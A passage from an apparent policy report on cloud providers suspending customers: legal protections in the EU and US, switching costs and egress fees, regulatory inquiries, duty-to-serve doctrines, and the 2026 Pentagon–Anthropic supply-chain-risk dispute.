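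Public attention seems to help customers regain access. In 2016 Google quickly restored the account of CareSet, a company, after an employee's complaint spread on Twitter, according to Fortune (2016). Noah had a viral post and, as Sharma pointed out, a direct contact at Google DeepMind. These cases don't prove that attention made the difference, since SSLMate's middle suspension ended without any, and accounts restored quietly go unreported. A well-placed contact probably helps too. When Kragekjaer (2026) asked for help on Google's security forum, someone replied that customers with an account manager should call that person, who can reach compliance staff that ordinary users cannot. Railway had an account manager and regained access to its account within minutes.

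In 2018 Google suspended a company's system for monitoring hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants. It then announced changes to stop sudden suspensions, as 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* reported, but the SSLMate and Railway suspensions came later. Most of the public complaints collected here concern Google. Its customers may just complain more openly, so this is weak evidence that AWS or Microsoft makes fewer mistakes.

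### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives customers a bit more than their contracts do. It covers hosting, which means storing information at a customer's request, and its recitals list cloud computing as an example. If a host suspends a service or an account because a customer's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms, Article 17 requires the host to send the customer a clear statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts relied on, the legal rule or contract term, whether software made the decision, and how the customer can challenge it.

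The host must send the statement by the date the restriction starts, so it can wait until it cuts the customer off. Article 17 would have entitled a European company in SSLMate's position to reasons, but not to a warning.

The article also does not cover suspension for an unpaid bill. It is less clear whether it covers suspension for a suspected hijacking, where the provider objects to how somebody is using a machine. The provider could argue that such use has nothing to do with the customer's "information", but the customer could answer that a mining program is information that somebody stored on the machine, and that mining breaks the terms.

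The right of appeal is narrower still, because it applies only to online platforms, which spread customers' information to the public, such as social networks. Article 20 requires platforms to offer a free internal complaints system for at least six months after a decision, and software alone may not decide the outcome. Article 21 adds independent bodies that settle disputes out of court. Under the act's recitals, a cloud service does not become a platform merely because it supplies the machines behind one, so a company that loses all its servers has a weaker right of appeal than a European user who loses a social media account.

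The Digital Services Act gives EU cloud customers some other protections. Article 14 requires hosts to apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, Article 53 lets customers complain to a national regulator, and Article 54 lets them seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the act. A company suspended without being given reasons could use all three, but to get compensation it would have to show that the missing explanation, rather than the suspension, caused its loss.

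Other European laws help in particular situations:

- **Data Act.** Article 13 makes unfair terms about data unenforceable when one business imposes them on another. It presumes that a term is unfair if it allows termination at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds, or prevents the weaker party from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time. A terminated AWS customer could use this against the clause that denies data retrieval after a breach. How far the article reaches into the rest of a cloud contract is uncertain.
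- **Data protection law.** Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to human review of many purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. This could help a self-employed developer, but a company cannot claim it.
- **Platform rules.** A 2019 regulation on fairness for businesses that sell through online intermediaries provided for reasons and 30 days' notice before termination. It was written for app stores and marketplaces, so renting a server falls outside it, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal it.

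### What an American customer has

No general U.S. federal law requires a cloud provider to warn a business customer, explain a suspension or hear an appeal. The customer can rely on the contract, the courts and whatever procedure the provider offers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including ones that hurt small firms. If Google promised to warn users before disabling a service and routinely failed to, the commission could treat the promise as deceptive. But customers cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act themselves, and the commission is unlikely to act over one lost account.

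Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects companies that act in good faith to restrict material they consider objectionable. A provider that suspended a customer over content could raise this protection as a defense.

Courts can still give a customer something like a hearing, and providers sometimes offer one voluntarily, but a small customer cannot count on either. Microsoft restored Nayara's services just before a judge in Delhi was due to hear the case. Microsoft also invited the Israeli defense ministry to show that the ministry's use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

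### Missing numbers

No large cloud provider seems to publish how many customers it suspends across all causes, how many of those suspensions are mistakes, or how many it reverses. In its November statement, Google called false positives "rare" without giving a figure. Mistakes could fairly be called rare and still affect many customers. For example, a hypothetical provider that suspended 100,000 accounts a month and was right 99 percent of the time would lock out 1,000 innocent customers a month.

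The big providers report how often governments demand customers' data, but those reports leave out cutoffs. The Digital Services Act requires all but small hosts to report at least once a year on their content moderation, including the possible error rate of their automated tools. These reports need not cover suspensions for unpaid bills or, on a narrow reading of the Act, for suspected hijacking.

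Without better figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one provider is more careful than another, whether small customers suffer more mistakes than large ones, or whether Google's 2018 reforms worked and its latest ones will. The rise in complaints that ErikaB noticed could mean that Google's software had become stricter, that thieves were stealing more keys, or that Google had more customers. A useful report would give the number of suspensions by cause, the share reversed, and the typical wait, none of which would identify a customer or help a criminal much.

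### Should notice be mandatory?

The main argument for a legal duty is that providers make mistakes. A customer has information that the provider's software lacks, such as why an idle account has become active again, and a warning lets the customer explain. The more a business depends on the provider, the more a mistake harms it, and the provider bears almost none of that harm. Giving reasons also makes the provider accountable, because a company that has to name the rule it applied can't easily change its explanation later.

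Providers have good reasons for not giving notice, but most apply only to notice before a cutoff. A server that is stealing passwords should go offline immediately, because an hour's warning would allow another hour of theft. Telling the owner once the server is off does no further harm. However, a hijacker may control the owner's email, so the provider needs a second contact. A second contact would have helped Ayer too.

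Advance notice could also tip off criminals, as a warning to NSO Group might have done. But once AWS had shut down NSO's spyware servers, NSO knew anyway. Giving reasons is riskier than giving notice. If a provider told miners that it flags any machine running above 90 percent of capacity, they would run at 85. The provider could instead name the machine and the rule without describing its detection method, which would have been enough for the company that couldn't find its hijacked resources.

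Secrecy orders are a stronger objection, though a narrow one. An American court can forbid a provider to tell a customer about a demand for the customer's data. A customer will notice a cutoff, so an order could at most hide the reason for it. The Digital Services Act already has a workable rule for official orders against illegal content, which requires the provider to tell the customer about the order but lets the authority delay that notice. Sanctions rarely raise the problem, because OFAC publishes its list.

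Customer privacy is a reason for a provider not to explain a suspension publicly, and it may be part of why Google said so little about Railway. It doesn't justify withholding the explanation from the customer, though the provider can leave out information about other people, such as the name of whoever complained.

So the case for requiring providers to give reasons afterward remains fairly strong despite these objections, with an exception for secrecy orders and perhaps another for mass-produced fake accounts. Article 17 makes a similar exception for spam. A right to appeal would be harder to provide, because someone with 1,000 false identities could file 1,000 appeals and delay those of honest customers. A provider could reduce the problem by first reviewing appeals from customers with a record of paid bills, though this would put new businesses at a disadvantage.

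Only a check before the suspension could have prevented Railway's eight-hour outage, and it might have cost little. In the earlier hypothetical example, a thief with 1,000 hijacked machines cost $1,000 an hour. Railway's normal bill is about $2,700 an hour, and Google reversed the suspension seven minutes after the urgent ticket. If Google had called Railway's account manager and waited an hour before acting, it would probably have found the mistake while risking very little money. A rule requiring a call and a wait would need an exception for accounts that are attacking other people, since the harm falls on someone other than the provider. It would also mostly protect large customers, because a provider can't phone everyone it suspects. For a firm the size of SSLMate, the nearest substitute is an automated warning with a short deadline, sent to an address that the suspension won't disable.

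## How do switching costs decide how much a cutoff hurts?

A warning is useful only to a customer that can move before the deadline. After Hetzner blocked the Solana validators, nearly all of them were running elsewhere within days, while large Russian banks asked to be given years to replace their foreign software. The industry uses the term "lock-in" for the costs and delays that keep a customer from moving.

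A rough estimate of the harm from a cutoff is:

*harm = daily loss × (days to recover − days of notice) + cost of moving and rebuilding*

A customer that gets enough notice to switch providers before the cutoff loses nothing to downtime. The hypothetical software company whose provider mistook it for a password thief lost about $71,000 a day for seven days and spent $30,000 on contractors, or about $530,000 in all. With three days' notice, and contractors who started at once, the total would have been about $316,000.

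The daily loss depends on what the system does. An online shop loses sales from the first minute, while a firm that opens its archive once a month may not notice for weeks. The daily loss also tends to grow as the outage continues, because customers who would wait a day won't wait a month, so a single daily figure probably understates the loss from a long outage.

An outage ends when the provider restores the account or when the customer gets its systems running elsewhere, whichever comes first. Railway was back in eight hours because Google reversed its decision. Notice helps only if somebody reads it and the customer can still reach its data. The cost of moving includes engineers' time, a second set of machines, and the egress fee, the charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. These costs don't include data the customer never gets back, which could be the largest loss.

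### Moving 10 petabytes

Suppose an American company keeps 10 petabytes (80 million gigabits) of medical scans on AWS. Copying them takes about 93 days over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or about 9 days at 100 gigabits per second. Both figures assume that the connection runs at full speed the whole time and that no data has to be resent.

AWS charges by the gigabyte to transfer data out, at rates that fall as the monthly total rises. *What is AWS data transfer pricing?*, by AWS's competitor Cloudflare, lists rates of 9 cents a gigabyte for the first 50 terabytes, 7 cents for the next 100 and 5 cents after that. If the company moved everything in one month, it would pay $4,500, $7,000 and $492,500 at these three rates, or $504,000 in total. Spreading the transfer over four months would add about $12,000, because the higher rates start again each month. The company would probably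 pay less, since AWS asks customers who send more than 500 terabytes a month to contact it, according to its *Amazon EC2* price page.

Suppose that, in addition to the $500,000, the company loses $100,000 for each day offline and needs 20 engineers, at $20,000 a month each, to spend 60 days rebuilding its software elsewhere while the data copies. The engineers would cost about $800,000, and if the company were offline for all 60 days, it would lose another $6 million.

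| Situation | Days offline | Lost income | Moving and rebuilding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, no notice | 93 | $9.3 million | $1.3 million | $10.6 million |
| 100 gigabits per second, no notice | 60 | $6.0 million | $1.3 million | $7.3 million |
| The same, with the egress fee waived | 60 | $6.0 million | $0.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 100 gigabits per second, 30 days' notice | 30 | $3.0 million | $1.3 million | $4.3 million |

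Waiving the fee saves 7 percent of the loss. A month's notice saves 41 percent, and the faster connection saves $3.3 million.

The table optimistically assumes that the company can read its data until it has finished copying. AWS's contract gives a departing customer 30 days to retrieve its content. At 10 gigabits per second, the company would copy about a third of its scans in that time.

Evidence from customers also suggests that the egress fee is usually a minor cost. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law in the UK, calculated what customers of AWS, Microsoft and Google would pay at list rates to move all their stored data. According to the CMA's *Appendix M*, the average customer would pay at most 5 percent of its annual cloud spending each year for three years, or at most 10 percent if it paid all at once. The smallest customers would pay the largest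 share of their spending. According to the CMA's *Appendix O*, one customer said that egress fees had never exceeded 0.5 percent of its monthly bill and that the main burden of switching was time and effort. Customers with years of accumulated data were more worried about the fees. One that was moving from Google to AWS let them influence which data it took.

### Other kinds of lock-in

The large providers sell databases that customers can't rent from anyone else, such as Amazon's DynamoDB and Google's BigQuery. A customer can export its records, but it wrote its programs to work with that particular database. To leave, it has to choose a replacement, convert the records, rewrite the programs' requests for data and test everything. A customer that uses PostgreSQL, a free database that all the big providers offer, avoids most of this work. According to *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While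 Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026), the French provider OVHcloud told the CMA that technical barriers were the most important obstacle to switching. OVHcloud would gain from easier switching, but the customers' evidence about fees also supports its claim.

Identity systems hold the rules for what each person and program may do. AWS, Microsoft and Google write these rules differently, so a hospital supplier switching providers with 5,000 rules would have to translate each one, and a mistake could lock out a nurse or expose medical scans to strangers. Some companies also use Microsoft's identity service to sign their staff in to other firms' software, so losing it could lock them out of that software too.

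Retraining staff adds to the delay. Engineers who have spent ten years on Azure can learn AWS, but they'll be slow and make mistakes at first, in the weeks when that does the company the most harm.

Microsoft's licensing can also make a customer's new cloud more expensive. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for products such as Windows Server than it charges some of its own cloud customers, and that customers mostly can't use their existing licenses on those two rivals' clouds.

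Many large customers promise to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that these agreements don't harm competition, because rivals can still profitably compete for the customers. That finding doesn't help a customer that still owes the money after a cutoff. A customer that Oracle terminates for a breach, for example, could end up paying both Oracle and its new provider.

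Customers who train or run AI models may also have to wait for chips. Dozens of companies can supply an ordinary web server within minutes, but providers often commit large blocks of the newest AI chips months ahead. When that happens, a customer can't fully recover until chips become available, however quickly its engineers work. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Software tuned for Google's chips can usually run on Nvidia's, but it may run slowly, and so need more chips, until someone retunes it.

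AI may shorten the rebuilding. In March 2026 the CMA expected AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching "at least to a degree" (*Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). Coding agents have improved since. If they cut the example company's 60 days of rebuilding to 15, it would be offline for 15 days with the faster connection but still for 93 days with the slower one.

The CMA found that fewer than 1 percent of customers switch providers in a year. Some of the rest told the regulator they were satisfied, but the inquiry concluded that barriers to switching lock customers in to their first choice. A customer that has never switched has no experience of doing so when a cutoff forces it to move.

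### Europe's right to switch

The EU's Data Act, which limits unfair contract terms about data, also gives cloud customers the right to move to a competitor or to their own machines. Its switching rules have applied since September 12, 2025. Techzine's *EU Data Act in force as of today* (2025) noted that large technology companies were already dropping transfer fees by then. A provider can't require more than two months' notice, and it must then usually complete the switch within 30 days, so the whole process can take as little as three months, according to PYMNTS. If 30 days isn't technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months. To finish in 30 days, the company with 10 petabytes would need a connection of at least 31 gigabits per second.

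The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper explains in *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* that the rules bind American providers that serve EU customers. Until January 12, 2027, providers may charge a switching customer only the direct costs of the switch. From that date, they may not charge for switching at all.

Two other charges will remain. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (2025), a provider may still impose a proportionate penalty on a customer that leaves early, for example six months into a one-year contract. It may also charge for data that a customer sends to a second provider while using both, though the act limits this charge to the provider's costs. A customer that keeps an up-to-date copy elsewhere in case of a cutoff is using both, so it can still be charged for sending that data.

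In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. For contracts signed by September 12, 2025, the proposal would exempt smaller providers, and services largely custom-built for one customer, from most of the switching duties. It would not exempt basic storage and servers, and it would keep the ban on switching charges, so hyperscalers' ordinary customers would lose little.

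Google, AWS and Microsoft began waiving egress fees for departing customers worldwide in early 2024, well before the law required it. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, AWS and Google customers needed approval and then had 60 days to finish moving, while Microsoft credited the fees only after the customer had moved its data and canceled every Azure subscription. A company that needed 93 days to copy its data would have missed the 60-day deadline, and also the 90-day deadline that AWS had adopted by March 2026.

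### The British inquiry

The CMA's inquiry ended on July 31, 2025, and found that competition in cloud services was not working well. AWS and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of the market for basic infrastructure. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on them individually.

On March 31, 2026, the board announced that it would not investigate the two companies' cloud services for the time being. Instead it accepted their promises to do the following for British customers:

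- charge no egress fees for at least 180 days to a customer that is leaving, even if it is leaving only one service
- charge no more than cost for moving data between clouds that a customer uses together
- connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's.

Kirkwood reports that the decision caused debate about whether the CMA was doing enough, since its own inquiry had recommended binding rules. AWS and Microsoft agreed to write their promises on fees into contracts, so customers can enforce them. The CMA can't fine either company for breaking these promises unless it first goes through the formal process, which it says it may still do.

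By October 2026, AWS and Microsoft had eliminated transfer fees for customers changing providers, according to the CMA. The regulator then turned to technical barriers, asking developers in November about identity systems and Kubernetes, a widely used open-source program for running software the same way on different clouds. Answers were due December 3, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). The next progress report is due in spring 2027.

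A separate investigation may do more about identity systems and databases. In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, a category that includes its identity services and SQL Server database, according to Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026). The final decision is due by February 13, 2027, and any rules would follow.

### Do these rights survive a suspension?

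All these measures are meant for a customer that has decided to leave and can still sign in. A suspended AWS customer can't reach its data, so free transfers don't help it. A suspended Azure customer can usually still copy its files, but under Microsoft's original waiver it would have to pay first and claim the money back later.

The Data Act's switching rules have no exception for suspended accounts. The contract continues during a suspension, so a customer could give notice that it was switching and demand its data. The provider would probably reply that it only has to keep up the service the contract promises, and that the contract allows suspension. The provider has the better argument about whether it must keep the machines running, but the customer seems to have the better argument about its data, since a provider could otherwise prevent switching by suspending anyone who tried. No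 court seems to have decided either point.

A customer that the provider has already terminated for breach is in a weaker position, because it may no longer have a contract to switch from. Even if it wins, it may wait three months for its data, during which the example company would lose $9 million.

Sanctions are a harder limit on the right to switch. If EU sanctions forbid a provider to serve a customer, that general right is unlikely to override the specific ban. The Data Act doesn't excuse providers because of American sanctions, so a French company that the United States had sanctioned could ask a French court for its 30-day transition. But, as with the blocking statute, the provider's American parent would probably rather break the European rule than the American one. The customer's best hope would be a temporary license from OFAC. In the Moscow Exchange's case, OFAC allowed two months,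 which is long enough to copy 10 petabytes at 100 gigabits per second but not at 10 gigabits per second.

### Backups and second providers

A customer that keeps a copy of its data elsewhere doesn't have to depend on these rights. Backups saved UniSuper's data, but the pension fund still needed 12 days to rebuild its systems.

For the company with 10 petabytes, the first copy would cost $504,000 at list prices, since the waivers don't cover customers who stay. If it added or changed 1 percent of its data each day, sending the changes would cost about $154,000 a month. Storing the copy at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte would cost another $200,000 a month. These monthly charges would total about $4.2 million a year. The backup would guarantee that the company kept its data, but the company would still need 60 days to rebuild its software after a cutoff.

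The company could also keep a second set of systems ready to take over. Suppose this brought the yearly cost to $5 million and reduced the outage to two days. A cutoff would then cost $200,000 instead of $7.3 million, saving $7.1 million each time. The arrangement would pay for itself on cutoffs alone only if they happened at least every 17 months or so. Hardly any honest company faces cutoffs that often, but second systems also protect against fires, ransomware and the provider's own breakdowns.

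A better plan for most companies is to copy only what they can't operate without. If the example company's patient records, software and settings came to 50 terabytes, the copy would take about 11 hours at 10 gigabits per second and cost $4,500. The company could then reopen with its current patients while it argued with the provider about the old scans.

Egress fees seem to hurt customers who want to use more than one provider more than they hurt customers who are leaving. One customer told the CMA that it kept its backups with AWS because of what it might cost to move the data to another company, even though AWS's backup service lacked features it wanted. That customer could lose its systems and its backups in the same suspension. Another said its fees for running on several clouds were ten times what it would pay to switch.

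Using several clouds is still uncommon among small and medium-sized customers, according to the CMA. Large customers do it more often, but most of their spending stays with one main provider, so the others may not have enough machines reserved to take over. The CMA's figures also overstate how many customers are protected against a cutoff, because its *Appendix I* counted a company as using several clouds even if its subsidiaries used different ones that never communicated. A company with its payroll on Azure and its website on AWS would probably count, but an AWS cutoff would still take down its website.

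There is little direct evidence that a second provider helps in a cutoff. The Solana validators are the best example, but thousands of other computers already held their data, which is true of few customers. Railway's machines outside Google didn't protect it because they relied on a directory at Google.

Other companies may have similar weak points without knowing it. A backup is useless if the only key that decrypts it is in the first provider's key store. A standby website is useless if the company registered its web address through the suspended account, or if staff need the first provider's identity service to sign in to the second. The only reliable way to find such problems is to turn off access to the main provider for a day and see what fails, though few companies would want to do this.

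A second provider helps most when one company makes a mistake or changes its mind about a customer. It helps less when the customer is notorious, as Parler found when six other hosts turned it away. A copy at Google does not protect a customer that AWS has cut off under American sanctions, because both companies must obey them. That customer would need to use a provider with no American parent or to keep its data on its own disks.

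## Should cloud providers be obliged to serve everyone?

Switching providers doesn't help a customer that every provider refuses. The usual proposal for such cases is a duty to serve, a legal obligation to accept customers on fair terms unless the provider has a permitted reason to refuse. Railways and telephone companies have worked under such duties for more than a century. Lawyers have tried to extend these duties to internet companies by arguing that the companies are common carriers, or that they control something their rivals can't do without. Others want legislators to regulate internet companies like utilities.

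### Holding oneself out to everyone

A common carrier is a business that offers to carry goods, passengers or messages for anyone who pays. A ferry operator that is a common carrier can't refuse a passenger for being unpopular, but it can refuse a crate of explosives or a passenger who won't pay.

To decide whether a business is a common carrier, American courts mainly ask whether it offers its services to the public. In *NARUC v. FCC*, a 1976 telecommunications case, a federal appeals court reasoned that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whom to serve and on what terms.

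Much of AWS's business might pass that test. AWS posts its prices, accepts almost anyone with an email address and a payment card, and said in 2010 that it did not screen new customers. But large customers negotiate their own contracts, so AWS could be a common carrier when it rents a student a $10 server but not when it reserves 10,000 chips for an AI developer.

AWS would also point to its terms, which ban some lawful uses and let it end any contract on 30 days' notice. If courts accepted those terms as proof that AWS never offered to serve everyone, any business could avoid the duty by reserving the right to refuse customers. How a provider actually treats applicants seems a better test, but no American court appears to have applied it to a cloud provider.

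Most of the legal disputes have been about social media. Florida passed a law in 2021 that likened large platforms to common carriers, and Bhagwat (2022) argues against the comparison in *Why Social Media Platforms are not Common Carriers*. Social networks rank and remove posts as part of their product. Cloud providers are more like telephone companies because they mostly don't look at what their customers store.

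The policy blog Wetmachine lists content hosting among the services that might need a duty not to discriminate, and argues that the duty would protect the companies too. Nobody demands that mobile networks stop selling phone service to white supremacists, because the public knows the networks have no choice. Under such a rule, AWS could have told Senator Lieberman's office in 2010 that it had to host WikiLeaks unless a court found the site illegal. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, opposes such a duty for social networks but accepts that such rules have a place in communications law.

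Some customers might prefer to rely on the Constitution. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment applied in Chickasaw, Alabama, a company-owned town. Nugent (2023), in *Social Media Isn’t a Public Function, but Maybe the Internet Is*, wants to revisit that doctrine to protect people whom private companies exclude from the internet. But the Court has moved the other way since 1946, ruling in 2019 that a private company does not take on the government's duties merely by hosting other people's speech.

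### Is hosting a kind of speech?

The First Amendment could also help providers, if refusing a customer counts as speech. The leading case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about the Florida law and a similar one in Texas. *First Amendment Governance* explains that the Supreme Court decided it on the requirements for a facial challenge, which is a challenge to a whole law rather than to one use of it, but still gave some guidance on platforms' rights. The majority treated choosing and ordering the posts in a feed as protected expression. It did not settle the status of services that only store or carry messages.

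AWS did not choose or order Parler's posts, and few readers would have taken them for Amazon's opinions. Even before the ruling, Volokh (2021) treated hosting and recommendation as separate functions. The Court also held in 2006 that Congress could require law schools to admit military recruiters, because hosting the recruiters did not make their message the school's. A duty to rent out servers would therefore probably survive a First Amendment challenge that would defeat a duty to display posts. A provider would have its best argument against such a duty if it refused a customer because of the customer's message, and almost none if it cut off a payroll company.

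### When the provider is also a rival

Competition law sometimes requires a powerful company to deal with its rivals. In the United States, this rule is called the essential facilities doctrine. Courts usually state it using the test from *MCI v. AT&T*, a 1983 appeals court ruling about a long-distance telephone company that needed AT&T's local lines. The rival has to prove all four factors below.

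| Factor | A social network that AWS cuts off | An AI developer that Google cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| A monopolist controls the facility | Unlikely: AWS has 26% of the world market | Unlikely: Google has 16% |
| The rival can't reasonably duplicate it | Doubtful: many companies rent out servers | Possible: AI data centers are costly and chips are scarce |
| The monopolist denies the rival its use | Usually not met: the customer isn't a rival | Met: Google sells its own AI models |
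| The monopolist could feasibly share it | Met | Met only if Google has chips to spare |

American courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market, so most claims against cloud providers would fail at the first factor. Parler's experience shows that a refused customer cannot always rely on other sellers. If six hosts each decide to refuse a customer, it can be left with nowhere to go even though none of them is a monopolist. An agreement among the hosts to refuse the customer would break antitrust law, but the customer would have to prove that they had agreed.

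Even if the newest chips were a separate market, as an AI developer could argue, the developer would still have several sellers to choose from. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or exceeded the performance of American rivals with a fraction of their resources, which makes it harder to claim that any one provider's machines are essential.

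The Supreme Court has doubts about the essential facilities doctrine. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it said that it had never recognized the doctrine and saw no need to accept or reject it. It worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from investing in infrastructure and that judges would end up setting prices. The Court left some room for claims against a company that ends a profitable arrangement to hurt a rival. A developer that had paid its bills for years could bring such a claim more easily than one that a provider refused at the start.

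*Monopolization in Generative AI Market* considers compute suppliers' refusals to deal and proposes "compute neutrality". Its suggestions range from amending the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, to nationalizing the supply of compute as a last resort. The suggestion to amend the Act suggests that it probably does not cover most refusals now.

European law used to be similarly strict. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that refusing access is abusive only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no real or potential substitute.

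The same court relaxed this in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to support an Italian app for charging electric cars. The court ruled that this refusal could be illegal even if the app could survive without Android Auto, because Google had built the system for other companies' apps as well as its own. Google could still refuse if access would endanger the system's security or be technically impossible.

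A cloud is an even clearer example of a system built for outsiders, so the ruling could save a European AI developer from proving that it can't operate without Azure. The developer would still have to prove that Microsoft was dominant, and European authorities seldom find dominance below a 40 percent share. AWS has about 30 percent of the European cloud market and Azure 25. A customer that doesn't compete with its provider gains little from either ruling.

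### Regulating compute like electricity

Legislators can avoid these tests by writing a duty to serve everyone into law. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) contains the fullest proposal for AI, which would treat computing capacity as a standard product, open to all kinds of uses, as electricity is. Cloud providers would have to serve everyone, with limited exceptions, and publish uniform prices. Without a rule on prices, a provider could get rid of a customer by charging it ten times as much as everyone else.

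Narechania and Sitaraman would also separate the cloud business from the business of making AI models. Their precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railroads from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A railroad that owns no coal mine has no reason to delay another mine's coal. But a separated cloud provider could still drop a customer for other reasons, so they want equal-access rules as well. They admit that these rules are harder to enforce, partly because businesses may be afraid to report a company they depend on.

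*From Private Bads to Public Goods* argues more broadly for regulating Google, Amazon and Facebook as public utilities. In return for serving everyone, a traditional utility usually gets benefits such as an exclusive territory or prices set high enough to cover its costs. Cloud providers compete with each other and have no such guarantee. The newsletter Discourse Magazine objects to neutrality mandates on related grounds, describing the cloud market as only moderately concentrated.

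A neutrality rule could also reduce investment. A developer that commits to renting 10,000 chips for three years makes it safer for a provider to buy them. The developer would have less reason to commit if a regulator might later make the provider divide the chips among other customers.

Scarcity makes equal treatment hard to define. Suppose a provider has 10,000 available AI chips and customers ask for 25,000. If it gives everyone 40 percent of what they asked for, a developer that wanted 5,000 gets 2,000, and its training run takes about two and a half times as long. Next time, everyone will ask for more than they need. If the provider serves whoever came first, new companies wait behind established ones. An auction gives the chips to the richest customers, who can already get chips. Ordinary servers don't raise this problem, so a duty to serve would be much easier to apply to a bookshop's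 website than to a training run.

The objection that providers would have to serve abusive customers is easier to answer. Electricity companies have to serve everyone, but they disconnect people who don't pay or who tamper with the meter. A cloud law could likewise let providers cut off customers for fraud or for attacks on others, without notice in urgent cases.

### Europe's gatekeeper inquiries

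The European Union is considering stricter rules for the two largest cloud providers, AWS and Azure. Its Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the big platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry into each provider under the act, and a third into whether the act suits cloud services.

Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services don't meet the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) announced on June 25 the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers anyway. It cited their size, customers' difficulty in leaving, and their AI tools, which have become a "decisive factor" when businesses choose a cloud. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face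 deeper scrutiny* (2026) reported that a final decision was due in November but might slip. The decision did slip, and in early December people close to the matter expected it within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change*. AWS says the market is already competitive and the Data Act covers part of the problem. Microsoft points to the growth of Google, which is not under investigation.

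If the Commission confirms its view, AWS and Azure will have six months to let rival services work with theirs, make it easier to move data, and stop favoring their own products. The Next Web's *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated breaches.

These duties would mostly help customers who want to leave, and do little for those whose providers want to drop them. The act requires gatekeepers to offer businesses fair and nondiscriminatory access, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission can extend some of the act's duties from one kind of service to another, so it could extend this one to cloud services without a new law. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act cloud services and AI in focus*, the third inquiry covers unbalanced contract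 terms, among other things. That could include one-sided rights to suspend or terminate, though the Commission doesn't seem to have proposed any change to them yet.

### Fair access to banks and the right to compute

American conservatives have pressed for something close to a duty to serve in banking, after complaints that banks had closed the accounts of gun makers, oil companies and political groups. In January 2021 a federal regulator adopted a rule requiring large banks to judge customers by their individual financial risk instead of refusing whole industries, but shelved it within weeks. An executive order of August 2025 revived the idea by calling for banking decisions based on individual, objective assessments. It also directed regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk in its own right.

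Under a similar cloud rule, Parler could have argued that AWS dropped it to avoid embarrassment, and AWS would have cited the threats against its drivers. Hetzner would have had to show what each Solana validator cost it, instead of citing a general ban. But the government has more reason to impose duties on banks than on cloud providers, because it insures bank deposits. It gives cloud providers contracts, but no comparable guarantee.

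"Right to compute" laws don't bind companies. Montana's 2025 law bars the state government from restricting people's lawful ownership and use of computing resources, unless the restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. A business in Helena could use it to challenge a state ban on AI servers, but not to stop AWS from closing its account. A cloud provider might even use the law to argue that a state duty to serve restricts the use of its own machines.

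### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government treated Anthropic's power to restrict how customers use its AI model, Claude, as a threat to national security. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts.

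In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits on the military's version of Claude and could not see how the military used it.

On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defense work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Carrying out the second threat would have directly imposed a duty to serve. Anthropic refused. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the department then designated the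 company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or interference by an "adversary" | Sabotage or interference by "any person" |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
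| Missing procedures | Violated due process | Harmless error |
| Result | For Anthropic, with a permanent injunction | For the department, 2 to 1 |

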